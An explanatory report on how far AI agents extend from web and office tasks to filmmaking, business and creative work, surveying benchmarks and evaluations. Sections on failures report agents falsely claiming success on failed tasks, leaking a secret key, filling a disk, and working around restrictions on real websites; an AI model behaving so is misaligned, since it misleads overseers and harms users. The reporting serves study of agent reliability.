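# How far AI agents can extend from web tasks to creative and managerial work

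## What the question asks and what would count as success

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or a bank account. Agents already browse the web, operate office software and build simple websites. How far they can extend to producing films, running businesses and building virtual worlds depends partly on what they can do and partly on what people will count as doing the job.

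Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature. Among AI companies, OpenAI stresses the system's independence in completing tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

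The model takes in text, and often images, outputs text, and then stops. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot click a button on its own. The scaffold, which engineers also call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but usage varies a good deal and "scaffold" can cover both.

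Suppose the goal is to change the delivery address on an order. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and the current web page. The model replies with a request to click on "My orders". The scaffold clicks and sends back the new page, the model requests the next action, and so on. After entering the address, a careful agent reopens the order to check that the change went through. All of this has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a job outgrows the window, the scaffold has to store notes elsewhere and put them back when they become relevant.

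### From web tasks to whole jobs

Changing an address is a typical web task. It is short, a mistake is usually easy to undo, and anyone can see whether it worked. Most of the test tasks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) are similar, taking a handful of commands on one system in a single session. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests harder office work that can involve a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. A program can still grade this work because it only has to check whether the correct data ended up in the right systems.

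Producing a film differs in all these respects. The work can last months. It includes a script, character design, perhaps hundreds of shots, dialogue, music and an edit, and skill at one of these is a poor predictor of skill at another. A choice made in the first week, such as the heroine's age, constrains every later shot. Only an audience, not a program, can establish whether the ending moves anyone. Running a business involves other people's money and reactions. A supplier need not return a payment, and customers who had a bad experience may leave. A virtual world has to keep working when visitors explore it in ways its builder didn't plan for.

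The claim under test is that, as models improve, the abilities that let agents complete web tasks will also let them do creative and managerial work. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a strong version of this claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He described an AI with every connection a remote worker has, which can act on the internet, order materials, direct people, make videos, and work on its own for days or weeks at a time, asking for clarification when needed. He thought such a system could be as little as one or two years away, though it could also be much further off.

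One argument for this is that remote workers do everything through a screen, so an agent with the same connections can in principle reach every part of the job. The other is that adding computing power and training tasks has made models predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill researchers can measure. If this trend continues, which Amodei grants is not certain, AI should overtake people at almost everything within a few years.

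The argument is weakest in its use of the word "measure". Researchers measure what they can score, which is easiest for short tasks with checkable results. Improvement on these tasks should carry over to making a film if that work is a very long series of them. But if filmmaking also requires taste, or memory that stays reliable for months, agents could keep improving at web tasks for years and still be unable to make a film.

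### Five choices that decide whether a job is done

Two people can agree on what an AI agent did while running an online shop and still disagree about whether it succeeded. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a test that seems hard to dispute. An AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale (Fortune, 2023).

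Whether an agent has succeeded depends on five choices: how much human help the rules allow, whose standard of quality applies, what budget of time and money the agent gets, whether the best of many attempts may count, and how long the result must last. Income and spending are easy to count, but they don't settle whether the agent succeeded if a person signed the contract with the factory, if the agent made its million on the fortieth attempt, or if it made the million in December and lost it to refunds in January.

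Human help comes at three levels, which are easiest to see in a single example, an imaginary twelve-minute film about a ferry pilot's last crossing.

- In *assisted* work a person does the job with AI tools. The director writes the script, has a model generate each shot, throws most of them away and cuts the rest together herself.
- In *supervised* work an agent does the job and a person corrects it. The agent writes, generates and edits; the director reads the draft, asks for a less sentimental ending and sends back a scene in which the pilot's beard disappears.
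- In *unassisted* work the agent has no human help. The director types a paragraph of instructions, sets a spending limit, and sees nothing until the film arrives.

An agent works end to end when it does every stage of a job itself, from the client's description of the work (the brief) to the finished result. A person can supervise the work and correct any stage, but if a person does a stage for the agent, the work is assisted rather than end to end.

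In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) divide the scale more finely, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. Consultants and approvers both supervise, but a consultant shapes the plan, while an approver mostly clears obstacles, such as a login screen or a payment that needs a signature.

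Their central point is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent may stop for permission at every step because its developers designed it to, so a person's involvement does not show that the agent needed help. Their proposed test for finding the least help an agent needs is to run a task with no help, then add help one level at a time until the agent passes. For a film, a log of that help would also have to record what the person decided, not just how long it took, because a director can rescue a bad script with one sentence.

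Someone has to judge the quality of a deliverable, meaning the finished set of files, or the product, that a client would receive. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, count a deliverable as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. For OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), experienced professionals compared AI deliverables with human ones without knowing which was which. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a member of the research group tried out agents on his own work and judged the results by whether he would actually use them. These standards could lead to very different judgments of the ferry film. The director may be content with the same file that a festival turns down and strangers decline to pay for.

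An agent can also succeed too slowly or expensively to be useful, so *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting time and cost alongside accuracy. Some evaluators fix both in advance. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run ten hours and five million tokens, and counts tokens the model writes twice as heavily as new tokens it reads. A tight limit, however, can make an agent look less capable than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first runs on the Remote Labor Index stopped after one hour, on projects that had taken human professionals 29 hours on average; its developers later extended the limit considerably. Agents work faster than people, so a one-hour limit is more reasonable than it sounds, but a failure at that point may be due more to the limit than to the agent's ability.

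An agent's measured success can depend heavily on whether it must succeed in every attempt or only one. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which researchers write as pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 97%, and its chance of three successes in a row is about 34%.

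The assumption of independence matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails at random from one that fails predictably on particular tasks. An agent that always completes the same seven of every ten bookings and never the other three also averages 70%, but its best-of-three score is still 70% because retrying doesn't help with bookings it cannot handle.

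Film directors routinely pick the best of many takes, so an agent may reasonably do the same. But if a human director makes the selection, the work is no longer unassisted, so an agent working alone needs to be a decent critic. A shopkeeper has less room for repeated attempts, because each one affects customers.

The last choice is how long a result must hold up, and test designers settle this one by default more often than the others. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a site's position in search results, and most other tests also judge work at handover. That is reasonable for a film. But for a shop or a virtual world, the job roughly begins at handover, when stock runs out, suppliers raise prices and visitors find the hole in the floor. Judging a shop at handover therefore measures an agent's web design but not its ability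 to run the shop.

### What high scores on separate tasks leave open

Most evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Brand and Burnham reviewed three that draw on professional work. In all three, the agent gets one prompt and hands in one set of outputs. No client changes her mind halfway through, and no company policy or strategy constrains the answer. In two of the three, the agent also receives exactly the information it needs. Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. They expected people to delegate more execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking.

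OpenAI concedes much the same about its own benchmark, one of the three. It gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. For the ferry film, the equivalent is deciding whether the story is worth a twelve-minute film. A benchmark task that begins with a finished script can't test that decision.

Even if a benchmark covered every part of a job, an agent's performance on the whole job would not simply be the average of its scores. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of essential tasks multiply, so one weak link lowers the value of everything else. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*,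 apply the model to AI and argue that indices which add up the risk to a job's separate tasks will overstate how many workers machines displace. They recommend looking at where the bottlenecks are instead.

If a job has ten stages, each of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, it completes the whole job about 60% of the time. That figure is probably too low for real work, because workers notice mistakes and fix them. If the agent can retry each failed stage once, the figure rises above 97%. But a retry only helps if the agent can tell that the stage failed. A program can detect a broken link much more easily than a dull scene, so an agent that recovers well from its errors on the web may not do so when making a film.

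Bottlenecks also shift as AI takes over parts of a job. In the Epoch AI essay's podcast example, if a model came to write better interview questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the live conversation, which nobody had previously thought of as the hard part. People often discover what else a job involves only after a machine has taken over the obvious part. The essay therefore warns that forecasts that reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it tend to give dates that are too early.

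Low scores are not conclusive either. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffolds in all three benchmarks held the models back to some degree. One of the Remote Labor Index scaffolds ran on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop does not work, so agents doing professional design had to use weaker substitutes. An agent that fails to make a watchable film may have failed because of the editing software its testers gave it, in which case a better scaffold could fix the problem without any improvement in the model.

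## What agents can do on the web and in office software

Web and office work is where agents have had the most practice, and the measurements show fairly precisely where they go wrong.

### One task, step by step

For example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab in which agents operate a full desktop computer, includes an expense claim task. The agent has to claim an employee's travel costs through an old-fashioned web portal, using receipts and e-tickets from an email account, charges from an online bank, account codes from a PDF guide, and the employee's own details from an earlier claim.

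In the scaffold's loop, the model usually receives the page as a screenshot and replies with a position on it, such as a click 412 pixels from the left edge and 230 from the top. When Anthropic released an early version of this in October 2024, it said that its model Claude counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic's Claude can now control computers like people do*. An agent can identify the right button and still miss it by a few pixels, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates with smartphone agents. Such misses are becoming rarer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate an item on a crowded professional screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

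A scaffold can send the model a text list of the page's headings, fields and buttons instead of a picture, and the model then names the button to click. The agent can also bypass the interface by writing code that works on the files or communicates directly with the service. In OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between code and clicking. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks where the underlying data was well organized and worse where a requirement appeared only on the visible page.

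After each action, the scaffold waits a few seconds and takes a new screenshot so the model can check the result. For example, if the agent enters the price from a booking confirmation and the portal shows an error because the receipt is for a different sum, the model can read the message, go back to the bank statement and enter the amount the employee paid.

The expense claim is hard because most of its traps produce no error message. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and an agent that doesn't check the inbox again will submit the form and see an ordinary confirmation page. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent in ways only the employee can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask. In tests in June 2026, models spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting their own mistakes.

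### Building a simple website

An agent can build a website using the same loop, with a terminal as well as a browser. Suppose the director of the ferry film asks for a page with a trailer, screening dates and a form for joining a mailing list. The agent writes the files that define the page's text, layout and behaviour, runs them on its own machine and opens the result in a browser. A screenshot at the width of a phone shows the trailer running off the edge, so the agent edits the layout and checks it again. Then it deploys the site by copying the files to a server that is always online and pointing a web address at it. Finally, it opens the public address, submits the form with a made-up name and checks that the name appears on the mailing list.

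Creating and testing a website is easier than the expense claim. The agent made everything on the page, so it has little hidden information to find, and it can undo nearly any mistake before a visitor sees it. OpenAI lists creating a website and checking that all its features work among GPT-6 Astra's uses. ChatGPT's Sites feature also hosts the result, which removes most of the deployment work.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra builds websites that look and work better. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that testers at Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own work, disliked the model, finding that it stopped too soon on end-to-end builds and couldn't vary its strong design defaults.

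Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web application framework, ranks models on a narrower kind of web development. Each model attempts 21 changes to an existing application, three times each. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 shared first place, each succeeding in 58 of 63 runs (92%). Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed at 90%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84%. Fable 5.1's median run took 5.4 minutes, and its 63 runs cost $75 in total.

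The failures are more informative than the ranking. In the previous round, Ruby on Rails found that only 8 of 24 runs succeeded on a task about erasing a user's account, which was modelled on European privacy law and had no clear finishing point. A task in which a visible bug hid a second one was even harder. In both cases, as with the expense claim, an agent can easily fix what it sees and stop too early.

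### Longer tasks and stricter scores

Agents scored far below people on the first tests of this kind. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues released WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14% of them, and people completed 78%. Xie and colleagues released the original OSWorld in 2024, with 369 tasks on real desktop systems. The best model completed 12%, and people completed 72%. GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026 with 75% on a corrected version of the tasks, according to the website Future Humanism (2026), and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June. But the median task in that set takes a person only about two minutes.

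OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks use 31 imitation web services, including email, banking and team chat, and a range of desktop programs, some of them professional creative software. New messages can arrive while the agent works, and a simulated user answers its questions. When the agent finishes, a program compares the final state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. A language model grades items that require visual judgment, such as whether an edited image meets the requirements, which make up about 12% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task. The strict pass rate is the share of tasks in which it satisfies every checkpoint.

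In June 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.8, earned more than half the available credit but fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks, at roughly $72 per task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. That page gives only Fable 5.2's partial score, so the strict score is taken from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). "Offline" means the subset of tasks that work without an internet connection.

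| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Strict pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0, June | 49.5% | 13.0% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.0, August, with Anthropic's fixes | 72.9% | 36.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August, with Anthropic's fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August, offline | 72.6% | – | OpenAI |
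| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline | 79.5% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline | 89.3% | 55% | Anthropic; Mowshowitz |

The scores in these rows aren't directly comparable. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 after reporting and fixing faults in the tasks and grading scripts, whereas OpenAI compared its model with Claude scores from the official settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's run and 70.2% on the official offline tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0, so part of the rise since June probably comes from changes in the test and how testers ran it. Still, the best strict pass rate rose from about a fifth to more than half in five months, and repairs to the tasks seem unlikely to account for most of that.

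Agents are also getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Which score matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. The strict score matters to an employee who leaves an expense claim entirely to the agent, because a claim with one missing receipt will be returned. If a supervisor reviews the claim before it goes out, an agent that gets 90% of it right may save most of the effort, provided the supervisor can find what is missing or wrong without redoing the claim.

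OpenAI's main result for GPT-6.2 Astra in this area comes from a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which draws its tasks from 55 professional subfields. OpenAI reports that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. These scores include partial credit, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2's score covers 113 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra's covers 122. The result is also limited evidence about computer use, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks. On a browsing-only test by the company Browser Use, Mowshowitz reports a top score of 82%, achieved by the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

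### Why workflows score lower than single applications

In AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans's test of office work, agents send requests directly to simulated versions of 47 business applications instead of using a screen, so misplaced clicks cannot lower their scores. In one task, a video meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, work out which meeting to keep, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meeting numbers to the right chat channel. It should also check the inbox in case an email overrides the policy.

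In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test Shepard and Salimans built at the automation company Zapier. By November, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. Results vary by type of work. The top scores on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* are 68% in both marketing and operations, 46% in customer support, and 43% in human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads.

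The agents' main difficulty was knowing where to look for information, not carrying out individual steps. On simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97%. When Shepard and Salimans gave small models a hint sheet for the hard tasks, listing which requests to make but not what data to put in them, scores rose to around 80–100%. The agents would assume that customer details were in the customer database when they were in a spreadsheet, and give up after one or two general searches. Agents usually avoid this problem when a task stays within a single application, because everything relevant is in the place they have already opened.

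Grading widens the gap because an agent must meet every condition to earn anything, and workflows that touch more systems have more conditions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs a variant that measures the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking any rules. The best score on its *AutomationBench-AA* page is 79.3%, although the best models complete 94% of objectives if rule violations are ignored. An agent that meets 94% of objectives can still fail many whole workflows, because small shortfalls multiply as they do in a job of ten stages.

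Some of the gap is also by design, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. They added irrelevant records, similar names and policies that override the obvious choice. Real offices contain all of these, but not necessarily in every task. A score of 54% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would fail at almost half of a typical clerk's routine.

### What failures look like

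Agents usually do some work on the tasks they fail. On AutomationBench, a common failure is to miss items. An agent given twelve emails to process, for example, handles some correctly and then writes a summary as if it had handled them all. In OSWorld 2.0, agents lost track of requirements they had read earlier and guessed when they should have asked.

When an agent fails a task, it usually reports success. Shepard and Salimans found that the best model in April did this in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. The rates may well be lower now, since Anthropic found its September model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But if the rates are still close to April's, a supervisor who reads only the agent's final message will miss most of the failures, and to catch them she has to check the inbox or database herself.

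Other failures do damage outside the task. One agent in OSWorld 2.0 uploaded a software project as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and ended up filling the disk. Newer models appear to be more careful. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

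Researchers can reset an imitation website after a bad run, but not a real one. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The persistence that helps an agent get past a broken form can also lead it to bypass a deliberate restriction.

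### Which parts of larger jobs are web tasks

Shepard and Salimans included a task in AutomationBench only if a program could check from the final data whether the agent had succeeded. When a task required judgment, such as assessing how promising a potential customer was, the agent had to record its conclusion in a field, and the program compared it with the expected answer. The same rule is a fair guide to which parts of a larger job are web tasks.

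An agent can order stock once someone has decided what to buy. It finds the supplier's page, enters 200 units and the delivery address, pays, and checks the confirmation. It can also publish a product page, and it can buy advertising in the sense of uploading the picture, choosing an audience and setting a daily spending limit. A shop needs steps like these every day. Making a film involves more of them than one might expect, from booking a sound studio to filling in festival entry forms.

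Deciding whether to order 200 units or 50 is a different kind of work from placing the order. The right quantity isn't in any spreadsheet, and the agent finds out weeks later whether it ordered too little or too much. Negotiating with the supplier resembles a web task because it happens by email, but the result depends on what the supplier will accept. An advertisement can run on time, within budget and in front of the chosen audience without persuading anyone, so a 68% score on marketing workflows is evidence that an agent can set up a campaign, but not that the campaign will sell the product.

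## Tests on commissioned creative and professional work

An advertisement is easier to judge than the success of its campaign, which nobody can know until the campaign has run. Judging the advertisement is easier still if a professional has already made one from the same brief. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses this kind of comparison for 240 freelance projects. It gives an agent the instructions and files that the professional worked from, and people compare the two results.

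### How the Remote Labor Index works

To collect the projects, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average. They added a few dozen projects from other sources, mostly found online and used with permission. After several rounds of checking, they kept 240 projects, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The set includes games, product designs, buildings, animations, audio and data analyses, and it focuses much less on programming and report writing than earlier tests of agents did.

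Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, about seven times as long as the median task in OSWorld 2.0, and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours, and some cost more than $10,000, which raises the average cost to $633. Mazeika and colleagues published ten projects and keep the other 230 private so that the answers don't end up in training data.

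The brief leaves nothing out because the freelancer who did the job also supplied it. Real clients often forget to mention things.

Three evaluators compare each of the agent's deliverables with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal to the professional's, or accept it as better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least equal.

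Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, lists of requirements that an evaluator marks one by one. They found that a design could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so evaluators now judge each deliverable as a whole. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes per deliverable and take 11 on average. They agree 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because almost every deliverable fails, and evaluators who rejected everything unseen would agree even more often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

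The RLI leaves out a good deal of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs with physical labour, such as local photography, and jobs that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to judge and anything that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. Running a business consists largely of these excluded kinds of work, as does a fair part of making a film. Even an agent with an automation rate of 100% on the RLI might therefore be bad at both.

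### What the first agents got wrong

In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, from Butterfly Effect. It completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, and GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total, or just under $290 each, less than half the average for the whole set.

Mazeika and colleagues then read the evaluators' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations and sorted the problems into four groups. A deliverable could have problems from more than one group.

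| Problem | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files; wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

Better scaffolds should catch many of the empty files and truncated videos, but poor quality is harder to fix. Some of the web games, for example, worked properly but failed because their graphics looked amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues also traced many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, particularly in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking around a building or playing the game.

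The few successes included a surprising amount of creative work. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, added music to the beginning and end of a voice-over, and designed logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. A single tool or piece of code can produce nearly the whole deliverable in most of these jobs. An agent that can make a good image for an advertisement may still be unable to make a sixty-second video whose images are consistent with each other.

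### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By early summer 2026 the highest published automation rate on the RLI was 4.2%, held by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the RLI's developers added three results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). GPT-5.5 automated 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 automated 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or 38 of 240. With a sample of that size, Fable 5's result is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 21%, but not with one near 2.5%.

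The developers changed the setup as well as the models. In October 2025 the agents ran either in a scaffold built by Scale AI, which develops the RLI with the Center for AI Safety, or in an open one called OpenHands. The first runs had the one-hour limit that Brand and Burnham criticized. In July 2026 the models ran in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, with an added tool for operating a screen. They had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video, and a powerful graphics processor for rendering. Each project could take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized each draft so that the first could revise it.

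The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions, and the published results don't separate the two. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code in July. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was larger, at up to $150 per project compared with $50, but the Center for AI Safety raised the limit mainly because Fable 5 costs more per token. So better models probably account for a substantial part of the improvement.

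An agent run that uses the full $150 budget costs three quarters as much as the human work on the median project, and on about five projects out of six the client would still have to hire a freelancer afterwards.

Some early reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026), the evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had completed 35 of them. If it had failed all 22 unscored projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so it presumably covers the full set and includes three successes among those 22 projects.

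Newer models don't always score higher. The Decoder points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, below much older systems. But the best models have kept improving since July. Mowshowitz calls the RLI result a "large and important gain" among Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2, and thinks it is enough to show that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. The July figure of 15.8% is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what agents could do by the end of 2026.

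### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center for AI Safety published three projects side by side with the professionals' versions.

The first client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The deliverables were a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's version was much better than the earlier models', but the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. A casual viewer might not notice this in the pictures, but a jeweller working from the 3D model would have to redesign the prongs.

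For Skyline Tree Services, the agent had to make a cartoon advertisement of about 60 seconds that explained how the company looks after trees and made the company seem trustworthy. The only input file was a recorded voice-over, so the agent had to invent all the visuals and fit them to the words. The newer models drew noticeably better pictures, with smoother movement that matched the voice more closely. This is the closest of the three projects to film-making, though the ferry film would be twelve times as long.

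The floor-plan client supplied a scan of the official property plan, photographs and measurements. The agent had to turn these into a clean plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts, and produce photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Here too the newer models were more accurate, and Fable 5 was the best of them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety still relies on human evaluators after trying an automated judge.

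The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work. They were still much better than an 8-second video delivered in place of an 8-minute one. If these examples are typical, the best agents now tend to deliver complete work that a specialist would send back but a non-specialist client could easily approve by mistake.

### Agents doing Epoch AI's own work

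The RLI's evaluators have to imagine what a client would accept, because no client is waiting for work such as the ring. An employer that tests agents on its own work knows what it would accept. An Epoch AI researcher had earlier tried agents on his own tasks, and they failed every one. In October 2026, Epoch AI extended the experiment to other people's jobs.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

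Epoch AI's staff marked the results against rubrics based on what they expect from one another. A score of 100% would mean they could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

The 65% average reflects partly completed work across the 11 tasks. An agent that met about two thirds of the requirements on each task would average around 65% and finish none of them. Doing seven tasks perfectly and making no progress on the other four would give a similar average, 64%, but Epoch AI could then delegate seven tasks to the agent.

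The missing third also tends to be harder. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report might well earn credit on a rubric for running the experiment, tabulating the results and writing them up clearly, even though its conclusion was wrong. A supervisor would have to trace the error to the setup, which may take longer than fixing a dozen smaller mistakes.

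Judgment was also the problem in graphic design. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a graph too crowded to communicate anything effectively. The human designer made a simple, clean chart. In general, the leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to infer a standard from examples or interpret a result. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

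Chart-making was the only task that met the standard. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models improve. Removing tasks that agents can do makes the average score a poor measure of how much work agents are taking over, because the score on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% for years while staff hand over more and more of their work.

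In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two new models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

These tests cover 11 tasks at one organization, a research group that may be pickier than most employers because it publishes its work. But the evaluators understood the work and had a practical reason to want it automated.

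### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

GDPval is OpenAI's blind comparison of AI and human deliverables. According to Mazeika and colleagues, its first results showed AI near parity with people in the same year that the best agent on the RLI completed 2.5% of projects. They attribute the difference to the kind of work tested, since GDPval concentrated on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the RLI consists of whole specialist projects.

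OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer tokens.

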